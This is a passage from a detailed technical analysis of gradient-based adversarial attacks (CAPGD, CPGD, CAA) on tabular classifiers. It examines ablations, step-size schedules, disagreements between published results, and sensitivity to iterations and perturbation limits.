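Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of adaptive steps by running CAPGD with a constant step and its other components unchanged. Robust accuracy rose on all 15 pairs outside CTU. The first five rows of the table give the rise in percentage points, which is how much adaptive steps raise the attack's success rate.

| Model | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
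| TabTransformer | 23.7 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| RLN | 17.6 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| VIME | 8.9 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| STG | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| TabNet | 15.1 | 1.0 | 32.1 |
| Average gain | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.0 |
| Average gap between CPGD and CAPGD | 57.1 | 49.4 | 28.2 |

Adaptive steps raise the success rate by between 0.9 points (RLN on LCLD) and 32.1 points (TabNet on WiDS), with a mean of 11.5 and a median of 10.5. The 95% confidence intervals with and without adaptive steps don't overlap for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, so the gain is always larger than the variation between seeds. These intervals cover only the randomness of the attack, so a retrained model could show a different gain.

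On the headline pair, the constant-step version still reduced robust accuracy to 34.6%, 57 points below CPGD's result. Across the 15 pairs, it flipped 34.4% of all records on average, while full CAPGD flipped 45.9%, about a third more. Adaptive steps may not account for all of that increase, because the constant-step version also lacks the best-point restart.

The gains on LCLD are small partly because the constant-step attack leaves little room for improvement. It already reduces robust accuracy to 1.1% on RLN, 3.6% on VIME and 7.3% on TabNet. Of the records that the constant-step attack fails to flip, the full attack flips 38% on URL, 34% on LCLD and 29% on WiDS, averaged over the five models. By this measure, the difference between datasets largely disappears.

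Adaptive steps help much more against some models than others. They flip 76% of the surviving records for TabNet on WiDS and 68% for TabTransformer on URL, but at most 12% for STG on any dataset. STG is also the hardest model to attack on all three datasets.

More attempts do not fully make up for a constant step. When Simonetto and colleagues pooled five seeds, the constant-step version flipped 83% of the records that either it or full CAPGD flipped, the lowest figure among the four ablations. With adaptive steps, five random starts alone reached 98%, even though the constant-step version also used the original start. Only about 1% of the pooled records flipped with a constant step but not with the full attack.

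### Why the effects do not add up

An ablation measures what a component contributes when all the others are present. These effects do not add up to CAPGD's lead over CPGD, as the results for two of the LCLD models show. All figures are in percentage points of robust accuracy.

| | RLN | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at each iteration | 5.1 | 11.2 |
| Original starting point | 1.2 | 10.9 |
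| Random starting point | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive step | 0.9 | 17.3 |
| Sum of the four effects | 8.6 | 50.3 |
| CAPGD's actual lead over CPGD | 68.1 | 42.4 |

On RLN, the sum is far too small, partly because components can substitute for each other. If the attack flips a record from both the original and the random starting point, removing one of them doesn't change the result, so the record counts towards neither effect. The sum also leaves out momentum, the storage of the best point and CAPGD's longer steps, since no ablation removed them.

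On TabTransformer, the losses from removing each component separately add up to more than the attack's total lead, because some records need several components at once. If a record flips only when the attack has both repair and a shrinking step, removing either one loses that record, so it appears twice in the sum.

For the same reason, dividing 11.5 by 44.9 does not show that adaptive steps account for a quarter of CAPGD's lead. Dividing the lead fairly would require running every combination of components and averaging what each component adds across every order in which they could be introduced. The paper tested five of the 12 combinations of repair (on or off), adaptive steps (on or off) and starting points (original, random or both).

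### Which constant step the ablation used

The measured gain also depends on the size of the constant step that replaced the adaptive one, which the paper does not give. TabularBench has a switch for the adaptive step, called adaptive_eps, but its reference page lists no setting for the step size and does not describe what the attack does when the switch is off.

The best evidence for the ablated attack's step size is the code of Torchattacks, whose structure TabularBench's attacks follow. Its APGD code sets the step size to 2ε before the first move and changes it only at checkpoints. If CAPGD's switch for adaptive steps disables those changes, the step stays at 2ε, which is 1.0 in these experiments. A very short constant step is unlikely either way, because the ablated attack still flipped the model's predictions for a third of all records.

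If the constant step was 2ε, both versions make the same first four moves under the published schedule, and the entire gain comes from the last six. A constant step of 2ε is also a crude alternative to adaptive steps. Any point within the limit is at most ε from the original record, so a step of 2ε ends at least ε away from that record, and projection always puts the candidate on the boundary. The attack therefore cannot produce a candidate inside the limit, even if the only valid, misclassified records are there.

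In a small invented example, one feature starts at 0 and ε is 0.5. The record is valid as long as the feature is at most 0.3, and the model changes its decision above 0.25, so the attack succeeds only if it ends between 0.25 and 0.3. The model's loss rises steadily with the feature, and above 0.3 the penalty rises ten times as fast as the loss. All three versions of the attack in the table start from the original record, use momentum and have nothing to repair. The middle version follows the published halving rules.

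| Move | Constant step of 1 | Step halving (step size) | Constant step of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 (1) | 0.125 |
| 2 | −0.125 | −0.125 (1) | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.188 (1) | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 (1) | 0.313 |
| 5 | −0.172 | 0.203 (1/2) | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.352 (1/2) | 0.270 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.201 (1/4) | 0.380 |
| 8 | −0.166 | 0.257 (1/8) | 0.314 |
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.365 (1/8) | 0.203 |
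| 10 | 0.500 | 0.298 (1/8) | 0.270 |

With a constant step of 1, the attack repeatedly overshoots the target, and the best valid point it finds is 0.188. With step halving, it follows the same path for four moves, then approaches the target and succeeds at moves 8 and 10. But a constant step of 1/8 (ε/4) also succeeds, at moves 6 and 10.

Simonetto and colleagues did not compare CAPGD with a tuned constant step, so the 11.5 points are the gain over a single constant step, probably a poor one. The gain over a well-chosen step could be much smaller. On image models, PGD with a step of ε/4 trailed APGD by only one to two points on average. A test would need to try only a few constant steps between ε/10 and 2ε, since ten steps shorter than ε/10 cannot add up to ε. Even if one of these matched CAPGD, adaptive steps would save the tester from finding the right value for each new model.

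### Why both attacks fail on CTU

On CTU, the network-traffic data, neither CPGD nor CAPGD succeeded on any record against any of the five models. More iterations do not seem to help. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAPGD's budget from 10 to 100 iterations as part of CAA, the robust accuracy of all five models stayed the same.

Valid, misclassified records do exist within the limit. MOEVA changed TabNet's prediction on every record it had classified correctly and lowered VIME's robust accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%. It lowered RLN's by only 3.8 points and did not lower TabTransformer's or STG's.

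More surprisingly, another search attack, BF*, cut TabNet's robust accuracy on CTU from 96.1% to 13.0%, even though it divides numerical features into bins and ignores relations between features. CTU has 360 such relations, and BF* probably satisfies them this often because it changes only a few features that they don't constrain. A gradient step under the L2 norm usually changes most of the features the attacker may alter, and CTU has 432 of those.

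#### Testing parts of the rule set

Simonetto and colleagues suspected that some of the constraints were especially hard for gradient attacks, so they reran the attacks while enforcing only some of them. The table gives robust accuracy under CAPGD. When they enforced only part of the set of ordering constraints, they averaged the results over five random selections.

| Rules in force | VIME | TabNet | RLN | TabTransformer | STG |
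|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the equation for packets sent | 95.1 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the equation for packets received | 95.1 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the 34 caps on bytes per packet | 0.0 | 31.4 | 75.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the 324 ordering rules | 95.1 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Half of the ordering rules | 93.2 | 84.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
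| A quarter of them | 37.8 | 59.9 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| A tenth of them | 11.3 | 43.0 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

With only the caps on bytes per packet, VIME's robust accuracy falls from 95.1% to zero. Such a cap usually leaves room for change, because a record whose packets average 500 bytes can change a lot before that average reaches 1,500. The ordering rules may leave no room. For example, if a port carried no traffic, its minimum, maximum and total are probably all zero, so any step that raises the minimum more than the maximum breaks a rule.

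A single equation is enough to stop CAPGD on all five models, and the 324 ordering rules together almost do the same. Removing one group at a time had no effect on CAPGD because at least two of these three obstacles always remained.

The same ordering rules hinder MOEVA but do not block it completely. CAA lowered VIME's robust accuracy to 40.8% under the full set of rules and to 2.4% without the ordering rules. CAPGD flipped no predictions in either case, so the whole difference came from MOEVA.

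Adding ordering rules lowers CAPGD's success rate more sharply on VIME than on TabNet. With a tenth of the rules, CAPGD flipped 88% of the records that VIME had classified correctly. If each additional tenth independently let the same share through, the success rate with half of the rules would be 0.88⁵, or about 53%, but it was 2%. This suggests that the penalties interfere with one another or jointly outweigh the model's loss. On TabNet, the same calculation gives 5% and the actual rate was 12%, so there is no sign of such interference.

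The constraints do not explain the results for TabTransformer and STG. Even with only the caps enforced, CAPGD gained one point on TabTransformer and nothing on STG, and CAA did no better. STG learns which features to use, and it may have selected features that the attacker cannot change, or cannot change enough within the limit. The paper does not report a run without any relations, which would show whether these two models resist the attack even when no relations are enforced.

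#### Equations with 90 features

Repair skips CTU's two 90-feature equations because each sets one sum of packet counts equal to another, leaving no single feature to overwrite. A developer could rewrite such an equation by moving all but one of the left-hand features to the other side. Repair would then work, but it would make the whole correction by changing the remaining feature. If the sums differed by 150 packets, that feature would change by 150, which might make it negative, push the record over the perturbation limit or break an ordering rule.

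Without repair, the attack has to reach equality through gradient steps. Suppose all 90 features have the same range, scaled from 0 to 1. The gradient of the penalty then has 90 entries of 1 or −1, and its length is √90, or about 9.5. A step of length η along it changes each feature by η/√90, and the difference between the two sums changes by

$$90\cdot\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{90}}=\sqrt{90}\,\eta\approx 9.5\,\eta$$

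The shortest usable step in a ten-iteration run is 1/32, which changes the difference by 0.30. If each feature runs from 0 to 1,000 packets, that is about 300 packets. Momentum shortens the move to three quarters of that, or about 220 packets. The attack can get closer to equality only if its overshoots cancel out. In a 100-iteration run, the shortest step is 1/128, which still changes the difference by about 74 packets. This fits the finding that extra iterations did not help.

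The earlier ten-move run, with an equation that repair skips, suggests how large a typical miss is. It came no closer than 0.016 to satisfying the equation. For 90 features with a range of 1,000 packets, that means the sums differ by 148 packets, far more than a tolerance for rounding errors would cover.

If packet counts have to be whole numbers, rounding can also make the two sums unequal. Suppose the sums match exactly before rounding, and rounding moves each of the 90 features by an independent fraction of a packet, with no overall bias towards either side. The difference between the sums then has a standard deviation of about 2.7 packets, and they still match only about one time in seven.

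A gradient attack could avoid most of this by never breaking the equations. Before each step, it would remove the part of the gradient that changes the difference between the sums. The original record satisfies both equations, so every later point in a run that starts there would too, apart from rounding. Projection and momentum would preserve this because the equations are linear. A random starting point would need one correction. This change alone would not make CAPGD effective on CTU, however, because CAPGD lowered robust accuracy by less than one point on every model even when only the 324 ordering rules were enforced.

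## Why published comparisons with CPGD disagree

In November 2023, a year before their conference paper on CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues released a preprint in which CPGD was usually the stronger attack. They tested three datasets (URL, LCLD and CTU) and three models (TabTransformer, RLN and VIME), training each model once normally and once on attacked records. Neither gradient attack worked on CTU. CPGD reached a lower robust accuracy than CAPGD in 10 of the 12 remaining combinations of dataset, model and training method.

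The table sets the results for the normally trained models beside those of the 2024 paper. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and model | CPGD, 2023 | CPGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2024 | MOEVA, 2023 | MOEVA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| URL, RLN | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| URL, VIME | 54.7 | 90.7 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
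| LCLD, TabTransformer | 58.4 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 27.1 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.9 | 68.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| LCLD, VIME | 13.7 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 |

CPGD was much weaker against RLN in the 2024 results than in the 2023 results. On URL, it left 21.7% robust accuracy in 2023 and 92.8% in 2024, when the model's accuracy before the attack was 94.4%. On LCLD, it left 1.9% in 2023 and had no effect in 2024.

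CPGD led on 10 of the 12 combinations in 2023, but its average lead of 6.1 percentage points came entirely from three loan models. It led by 23 to 26 points on these three (RLN and VIME with normal training, and VIME with adversarial training), and the two attacks were about level on average over the other nine. The lead also depended on the number of iterations. With 20 iterations instead of 10, CAPGD was ahead on 7 of the 12 combinations, and with 100 it was ahead on 8. This does not explain why the two publications disagree, because the 2024 experiments also used 10 iterations.

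### Evidence that the phishing models are the same

MOEVA's results on URL, including the confidence intervals, and the models' accuracies before the attack are identical in the two publications to the last printed digit. But MOEVA's running times differ slightly, which suggests that the group reran it on the same models with the same seeds. Both publications also give the same perturbation limit (an L2 distance of 0.5), ten iterations, five seeds and the same step-size schedule for CPGD.

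The loan models changed between the publications. Their accuracies before the attack differ by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and MOEVA's results differ by up to 4.3 points. The URL results are therefore more useful for finding the cause of the disagreement.

The group's view of CAPGD changed between the preprint and the 2024 workshop paper that TabularBench cites as CAPGD's source. *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, the workshop paper, presents CAPGD in its abstract as the first efficient attack of its kind. The preprint had given that description to CAA, which at that time ran CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA in turn. The 2024 paper does not cite the preprint.

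### How far CPGD can move in ten iterations

Both publications give CPGD's step size at iteration $k$ of a run of $K$ iterations as

$$\eta^{(k)}=\epsilon\times10^{-\left(1+\left\lfloor k/\lfloor K/M\rfloor\right\rfloor\right)},\qquad M=7$$

The half-brackets here mean rounding down. The schedule divides the run into stages of $\lfloor K/M\rfloor$ iterations and makes the step ten times shorter at each new stage. When $K=10$, $\lfloor 10/7\rfloor=1$, so every stage lasts a single iteration. If the attack scales its gradients to length 1, the whole run covers at most

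$$0.1\epsilon+0.01\epsilon+0.001\epsilon+\dots\approx0.11\epsilon$$

This total is a ninth of the allowed distance ε, or 0.056 when ε is 0.5. If the code numbers its iterations from 1 instead of 0, the total is ten times smaller.

The schedule works much better in long runs. In 2021, CPGD ran for 1,000 iterations, which under this formula gives 142 steps of each size and covers a total of almost 16ε. A run of 100 iterations makes 14 steps of each size and covers up to 1.56ε, so it can reach the perturbation limit within its first ten steps. A run needs about 63 iterations to reach the limit at all.

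A ten-iteration run is close to a one-step attack, because the first step covers 90% of the total distance. This step follows only the model's loss. If it violates a constraint, the other nine steps can reverse only about a ninth of it, because they add up to 0.011ε.

Whole-number features are even harder to change. Raising a count that ranges from 0 to 10 by one takes a move of 0.1, almost twice the total distance the attack can move in a run. If the attack rounds counts towards their original values, it cannot change any count that spans fewer than 18 units, even if it moves only that feature throughout the run. Many features in the phishing data are counts.

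### What this implies for the 81-point gap

CAPGD's first step is 2ε, 18 times the combined length of all CPGD's steps. If the 2024 experiments followed the printed schedule, CAPGD could use the full perturbation limit and CPGD only a ninth of it. The 81-point gap between them on URL with TabTransformer would then be little evidence of how much adaptive steps improve on a fixed schedule that works. The ablation supports this reading, since CAPGD with a constant step was already 57 points ahead of CPGD.

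The 2023 results are a stronger baseline for the same phishing models. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the 2024 version of CAPGD over three sets of CPGD results.

| URL model | Over CPGD, 2024 | Over CPGD, 2023, 10 iterations | Over CPGD, 2023, 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 81.0 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| RLN | 80.2 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| VIME | 34.4 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Average | 65.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

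The last column is the fairest in terms of computation, because CAPGD makes two runs of ten iterations in 2024. CAPGD loses most of its lead against the 2023 version of CPGD and is slightly behind on VIME. The exact figures deserve some caution because the comparison mixes results from two versions of the code, but the difference between 65 points and 5 or 6 is too large for that to explain.

### Why the schedule does not explain the 2023 results

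The arithmetic is not enough to explain the weak CPGD results, because the 2023 preprint reports a strong CPGD with the same schedule, the same ten iterations and gradients scaled to length 1. Two other experiments in the preprint's appendix suggest that the attack did not run as described.

One of the published comparisons varied the number of iterations. The table shows the distance the schedule allows and the robust accuracy CPGD reached on the three normally trained URL models.

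| Iterations | Steps of each size | Longest possible path | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11ε | 21.8 | 21.7 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.22ε | 16.8 | 23.8 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.78ε | 16.7 | 19.0 | 54.7 |
| 100 | 14 | 1.56ε | 17.2 | 19.5 | 54.6 |

Increasing the iterations from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points on TabTransformer, 2.2 on RLN and 0.1 on VIME. These drops are much smaller than expected, given that the distance the attack can travel grows 14-fold, from a small fraction of the limit to more than the limit.

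The other experiment varied the perturbation limit. With the limit halved to 0.25, CAA left robust accuracies of 31.5% on TabTransformer, 36.6% on RLN and 69.7% on VIME. With a limit of 0.5, CPGD alone left lower accuracies of 21.8%, 21.7% and 54.7%. If CPGD had moved each record by at most 0.056, all of its successful adversarial examples would also have been well within the 0.25 limit. The three attacks in CAA would then have failed to find such examples for at least 10 to 15% of all records. That is hard to believe, because one of the three is a broad evolutionary search.

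A random starting point does not remove the difficulty. The preprint's formula starts CPGD at the original record, but the results vary a little between seeds, so the code probably started at a random point within the limit. That point can be almost ε from the original, but with 63 features, typically only about ε/√63, or 0.13ε, of the distance lies along the gradient, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. Even with a favourable start, the full run would move the record a useful distance of only about 0.24ε, or 0.12, which is half of the smaller limit.

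The 2023 CPGD therefore almost certainly took longer steps than its formula allows. We still need to find out why, and what changed afterwards.

### Possible causes

#### Gradient scaling

In the 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues, the formulas for CPGD and CAPGD both use the raw gradient. If this is not just shorthand, CPGD's longest possible path was 0.11ε times the length of the gradient, which is even less than a ninth of the limit wherever the model is confident. This could have weakened the 2024 baseline further, but CAPGD worked well with the same notation.

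A different kind of scaling could explain why CPGD was strong in 2023. In his thesis, Simonetto writes that the original CPGD was built on a PGD step that follows the sign of the gradient. The preprint keeps the symbol sgn but redefines it as the gradient divided by its length. If the code still used the sign of each entry, the ten steps would cover up to 0.88ε instead of 0.11ε, because a vector of 63 entries that are all 1 or −1 has length √63, or about 7.9.

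This fits the results for TabTransformer, where robust accuracy drops between 10 and 20 iterations, as the attack becomes able to reach the last part of the limit, and then levels off. It fits VIME less well. Doubling the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered CPGD's robust accuracy on VIME by 22 points, so reaching the last eighth of the distance should have lowered it somewhat, yet extra iterations made no difference. A fixed step long enough to reach the limit within ten iterations would fit both models. The group built CPGD by extending the PGD code in Torchattacks and used that library's default settings, so the attack may have inherited such a step. Neither possibility is confirmed.

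#### Repair inside the loop

Both publications apply repair inside CPGD's loop. Even if they differed on this, the difference could not explain the phishing results, because removing repair from each iteration of CAPGD changes robust accuracy on URL by at most 0.1 points.

A change in repair could well explain the disagreement on the loan data. The 2023 preprint lists how often the attacks' outputs for TabTransformer satisfied each of nine constraints. CPGD's outputs satisfied all five equations every time and each of the other four rules at least 96% of the time, so repair clearly worked in that version.

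The preprint also includes runs in which the attacker knows nothing about the relations between features. In these runs, CPGD did not change robust accuracy on any of the three loan models, which matches the 2024 paper's results for ordinary CPGD. This suggests that CPGD's outputs broke an equation. Short steps alone might also leave accuracy unchanged, but about a third of the loans in the attacked class are misclassified before the attack, so many others probably lie close to the decision threshold, and even a move of 0.056 should flip a few.

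A possible reason is that the two versions used different repair operators. In 2023, CPGD and CAPGD shared one procedure that worked from the list of constraints. In the 2024 paper, only CAPGD uses such a procedure, and CPGD uses the older operator from 2021. If that operator missed an equation, or the group did not adapt it to the new version of the loan data, every altered loan would have failed. This is also unconfirmed, and it does not explain the phishing results. In the same runs without knowledge of the relations, the 2023 version of CPGD still lowered robust accuracy on URL with VIME to 57.0%, compared with 90.7% in 2024.

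#### One start or two

The change from one starting point to two applies only to CAPGD, so it cannot explain CPGD's collapse. CPGD may have switched from a random start to the original record between the two publications, but this would probably have had little effect. In a single CAPGD run on URL with RLN, robust accuracy is 14.9% from a random point and 14.8% from the original record.

The second start explains some of CAPGD's own improvement between the two publications. On URL with VIME, the 2024 version leaves 58.1% with only the random start, almost the same as the 58.2% from 2023. But on RLN, using one start instead of two weakens the attack by at most 2.3 points, while the publications differ by 14.0. On TabTransformer, it weakens the attack by at most 1.7 points, while the publications differ by 8.4. Repair has no effect on these two models, so something else about CAPGD also changed.

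#### A changed implementation

The results of both attacks changed without explanation while the models stayed the same, so the most likely common cause is a rewritten implementation. But the results moved in opposite directions for the two attacks, so a single correction to shared code is unlikely to explain everything.

The attacks may already have handled constraints differently in 2023, judging by their running times. On URL, with 14 relations, CPGD and CAPGD each took between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds on the normally trained models. On CTU, with 360 relations, CPGD took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds, while CAPGD took about 11. CAPGD does some extra work, such as comparing the losses of successive points, but that should not make it eight times slower over the same ten iterations. If the code for the two attacks differed in more than step size, momentum and restarts, even the 2023 comparison did not isolate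 the effects of those mechanisms.

The documentation of the released code does not show which step size either set of CPGD experiments used. TabularBench lists three attacks, MOEVA, CAPGD and CAA, and gives no settings for CPGD. Its page on adding new attacks links to the CAPGD implementation under the file name cpgd.py, whereas the reference page places CAPGD in a module called capgd, which suggests that someone renamed or reorganised the code.

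CPGD most plausibly followed the printed schedule in 2024 but not in 2023. This would explain the phishing results in both publications, though faulty repair may also have contributed to the results on the loan data. Running CPGD for ten iterations on the URL models and measuring how far each output lies from its original could test this explanation. Distances below 0.056 and a robust accuracy near 92% would confirm the schedule's role in 2024. Running the same code with a constant step of ε/4 would then show whether robust accuracy on TabTransformer and RLN returns to about 22%.

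### A third comparison from 2025

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) compared the attacks again in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, while testing their own method, CARDIFF. It alternates between PGD steps, corrections from a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy data back into realistic data) and steps that reduce constraint violations. They ran PGD, CPGD, CAPGD and CARDIFF five times each on TabularBench's version of the loan data. The comparison is not fully independent, because Maxime Cordy co-authored this paper and those that introduced CPGD and CAPGD.

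| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CAPGD left robust accuracy 20.6 points lower than CPGD did. The standard errors of the robust accuracies are about 0.01 points or less, so chance does not explain the order. Taken at face value, this supports the ranking in the 2024 paper, though the gap is much smaller than that paper's average of 49 points on the loan data.

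However, this table probably uses a different definition of robust accuracy, one that counts every misclassified record as a successful attack, even if the record is invalid. In 2021, plain PGD produced no valid loan applications, so it should have had almost no effect here if invalid outputs counted as failures. Instead, it beat CPGD. If invalid records count as successes, respecting the constraints can only make an attack less successful.

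CAPGD's constraint violation is 11 times CPGD's, which is surprising because CAPGD repairs equations at every iteration. The measure sums the squared violations of six relations, so a few bad records can dominate it. If 99 of 100 loans were valid and the other broke one rule by 126 units, the average would be about 158. The average therefore does not show how many of CAPGD's outputs were valid, and without that share, nobody can convert these results into the robust accuracy that earlier publications report.

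The description of the experiment also omits the perturbation limit, number of iterations and target model. The choice of model can reverse the ranking. In the 2023 preprint, CPGD was far ahead of CAPGD on the loan data with RLN and VIME, but CAPGD was ahead by 10.7 points with TabTransformer. If Dogoulis and colleagues attacked a model that behaves like TabTransformer, their ranking would agree with both earlier publications. Their results weakly support the 2024 account of which attack is stronger, but do not support a gap of 81 points.

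## Sensitivity to the remaining settings

Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD, like APGD, as parameter-free except for the number of iterations. Croce and Hein acknowledge that APGD has a few other adjustable parameters, which they fixed. "Parameter-free" therefore means that the user chooses only the number of iterations, not that other values of the fixed parameters would give the same results or that values chosen for images suit tabular data.

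| Setting | Value in CAPGD | Origin of the value | Published tests on tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 10 | Chosen for CAPGD; APGD usually runs for 100 | 5, 20 and 100, mostly within CAA |
| First step | 2ε | APGD | None, although it changes with ε |
| Division of the step at a checkpoint | By 2 | APGD | None |
| Momentum setting α | 0.75 | APGD | None |
| Threshold ρ | 0.75 | APGD | None; at ten iterations, any value above 2/3 and up to 1 gives the same run |
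| Checkpoint fractions | 0.22, 0.41, 0.57 and so on | APGD | None; the ablation only switched off adaptive steps altogether |
| Starting points | The original and one random point | Chosen for CAPGD | Each start alone |
| Penalty weight | 1 for every relation | CPGD | None |
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.5 | Chosen for the test bed | 0.25, 1 and 5, within CAA |

The perturbation limit is part of the task rather than the attack, but the table includes it because CAPGD uses it to set its first step.

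The claim is harder to defend for CAA, which Simonetto and colleagues also called parameter-free in their 2023 preprint. CAA includes MOEVA, and the 2024 paper criticises MOEVA for having many parameters to tune, such as the population size, the mutation rate and the number of generations.

### The number of iterations

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA with 5, 10, 20 and 100 CAPGD iterations and left MOEVA's budget unchanged. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the models, followed by the average over all 15 dataset-model pairs outside CTU. On CTU, the number of CAPGD iterations made no difference.

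| Dataset and model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiDS, TabNet | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 49.6 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| URL, TabNet | 13.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| URL, RLN | 12.2 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| URL, STG | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 9.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Average of 15 pairs | 30.5 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 26.9 |

Going from 10 to 20 iterations lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and going from 20 to 100 lowers it by another 0.2. The largest drop between 10 and 100 iterations is 3.7 points, for TabNet on WiDS. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the number of iterations has limited impact on CAA.

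That conclusion does not carry over to CAPGD. MOEVA attacks every record that CAPGD fails to flip, so flipping one more record with CAPGD lowers CAA's robust accuracy only if MOEVA would have missed it. The clearest case is STG on URL, where, at ten iterations, CAPGD alone leaves 72.6% robust accuracy, MOEVA alone leaves 58.2% and CAA leaves 58.0%. MOEVA therefore flips almost every record that CAPGD flips, and CAPGD could improve by many points without changing the combined result.

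The masking is weakest on WiDS, where running MOEVA after CAPGD lowers robust accuracy by only 2.1 more points on average, compared with 6.7 on URL and 5.5 on LCLD. The iteration count also matters most on WiDS, where going from 5 to 100 iterations lowers average robust accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 3.3 on URL and 1.1 on LCLD. This suggests that CAPGD alone is more sensitive to the iteration count on URL and LCLD than the table shows.

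The 2023 preprint, which tested CAPGD by itself, suggests the same thing. CAPGD outperformed CPGD on most combinations with 20 iterations but not with 10. However, the preprint tested an earlier version of the attack, which probably used different code.

More iterations can also make the attack weaker. For TabNet on URL, robust accuracy rises from 9.3% to 10.5% between 20 and 100 iterations, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. A longer run is not a shorter run with extra moves at the end, because the checkpoints move too. Under the published pseudocode, the iteration count changes the following:

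| Iterations | Moves guaranteed at full step size | Halvings that can affect a move | Smallest possible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | ε/2 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | ε/16 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 100 | 23 | 7 | ε/64 |

A longer run also has more chances to replace a successful record with an invalid one that has a higher penalised loss. Either effect could explain the rise. CAPGD may also have flipped more records overall but lost a few that MOEVA could not find.

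Running 20 iterations instead of 10 is worthwhile when time allows. The average gain is small, but the extra iterations add little time because CAPGD takes seconds. Using 100 iterations adds little to CAA, and nobody has measured what it adds to the current version of CAPGD alone.

### The perturbation limit

The perturbation limit affects the results far more than the number of iterations does. The same appendix gives CAA's robust accuracy at four limits, averaged here over the five models.

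| Dataset | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 48.2 | 27.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| WiDS | 58.6 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 5.2 |
| LCLD | 20.2 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 |

On LCLD, the average goes back up at the largest limit, ε = 5. Most of the increase comes from STG, whose robust accuracy falls from 53.6% at ε = 0.5 to 38.5% at ε = 1, then rises to 48.9% at ε = 5. TabTransformer rises from 2.2% to 7.1% and VIME from 0.3% to 2.2%. Outside LCLD, the only increase is for TabNet on WiDS, from 1.9% to 5.2%.

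On LCLD with STG, CAA flipped 27.9% of all records at ε = 1 but only 17.5% at ε = 5. This drop is a failure of the search. Every record within a distance of 1 from the original is also within a distance of 5, so every success at the smaller limit would still count at the larger one. At ε = 5, CAA therefore missed at least 37% of the successes it found at ε = 1.

The same failure can occur when the curve is flat. On CTU, CAA leaves RLN at 94.0% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, 1 and 5. But when Simonetto and colleagues gave MOEVA 1,000 generations instead of 100, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 fell to zero. The adversarial examples it found are also within the larger limits, so RLN was not robust at ε = 1 or 5 either.

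#### How the first step may contribute

At ε = 5, CAPGD's first step has length 10. If the step spreads evenly over LCLD's 47 columns, each column moves by 1.46 times its full range, and most features end up at their minimum or maximum. A limit of 5 hardly restrains the attack, because changing all 47 columns by half their range gives a distance of only 3.4.

If every checkpoint halves the step, the ten steps have lengths of 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31. Only the last two are shorter than 1, the limit in the run that worked better. An attack with these steps is likely to jump over solutions close to the original record.

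Long steps alone do not explain this, however. On URL, a step of 10 spread over 63 features moves each by 1.26 times its range, nearly as much as on LCLD, yet the attack flips almost every prediction. LCLD differs in its non-linear equations, which can conflict with the feature bounds when the limit is large.

Suppose the largest loan in the training data is 40,000 euros and the largest instalment is 1,500 euros, because only borrowers with low interest rates received large loans. If the attack raises the loan of an applicant who pays 2.5% a month to 40,000 euros over 36 months, the instalment formula requires 1,698 euros. No instalment satisfies both the formula and the 1,500-euro bound. Long steps make this conflict more likely because they push features to their extremes.

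#### Why CAPGD may not be responsible

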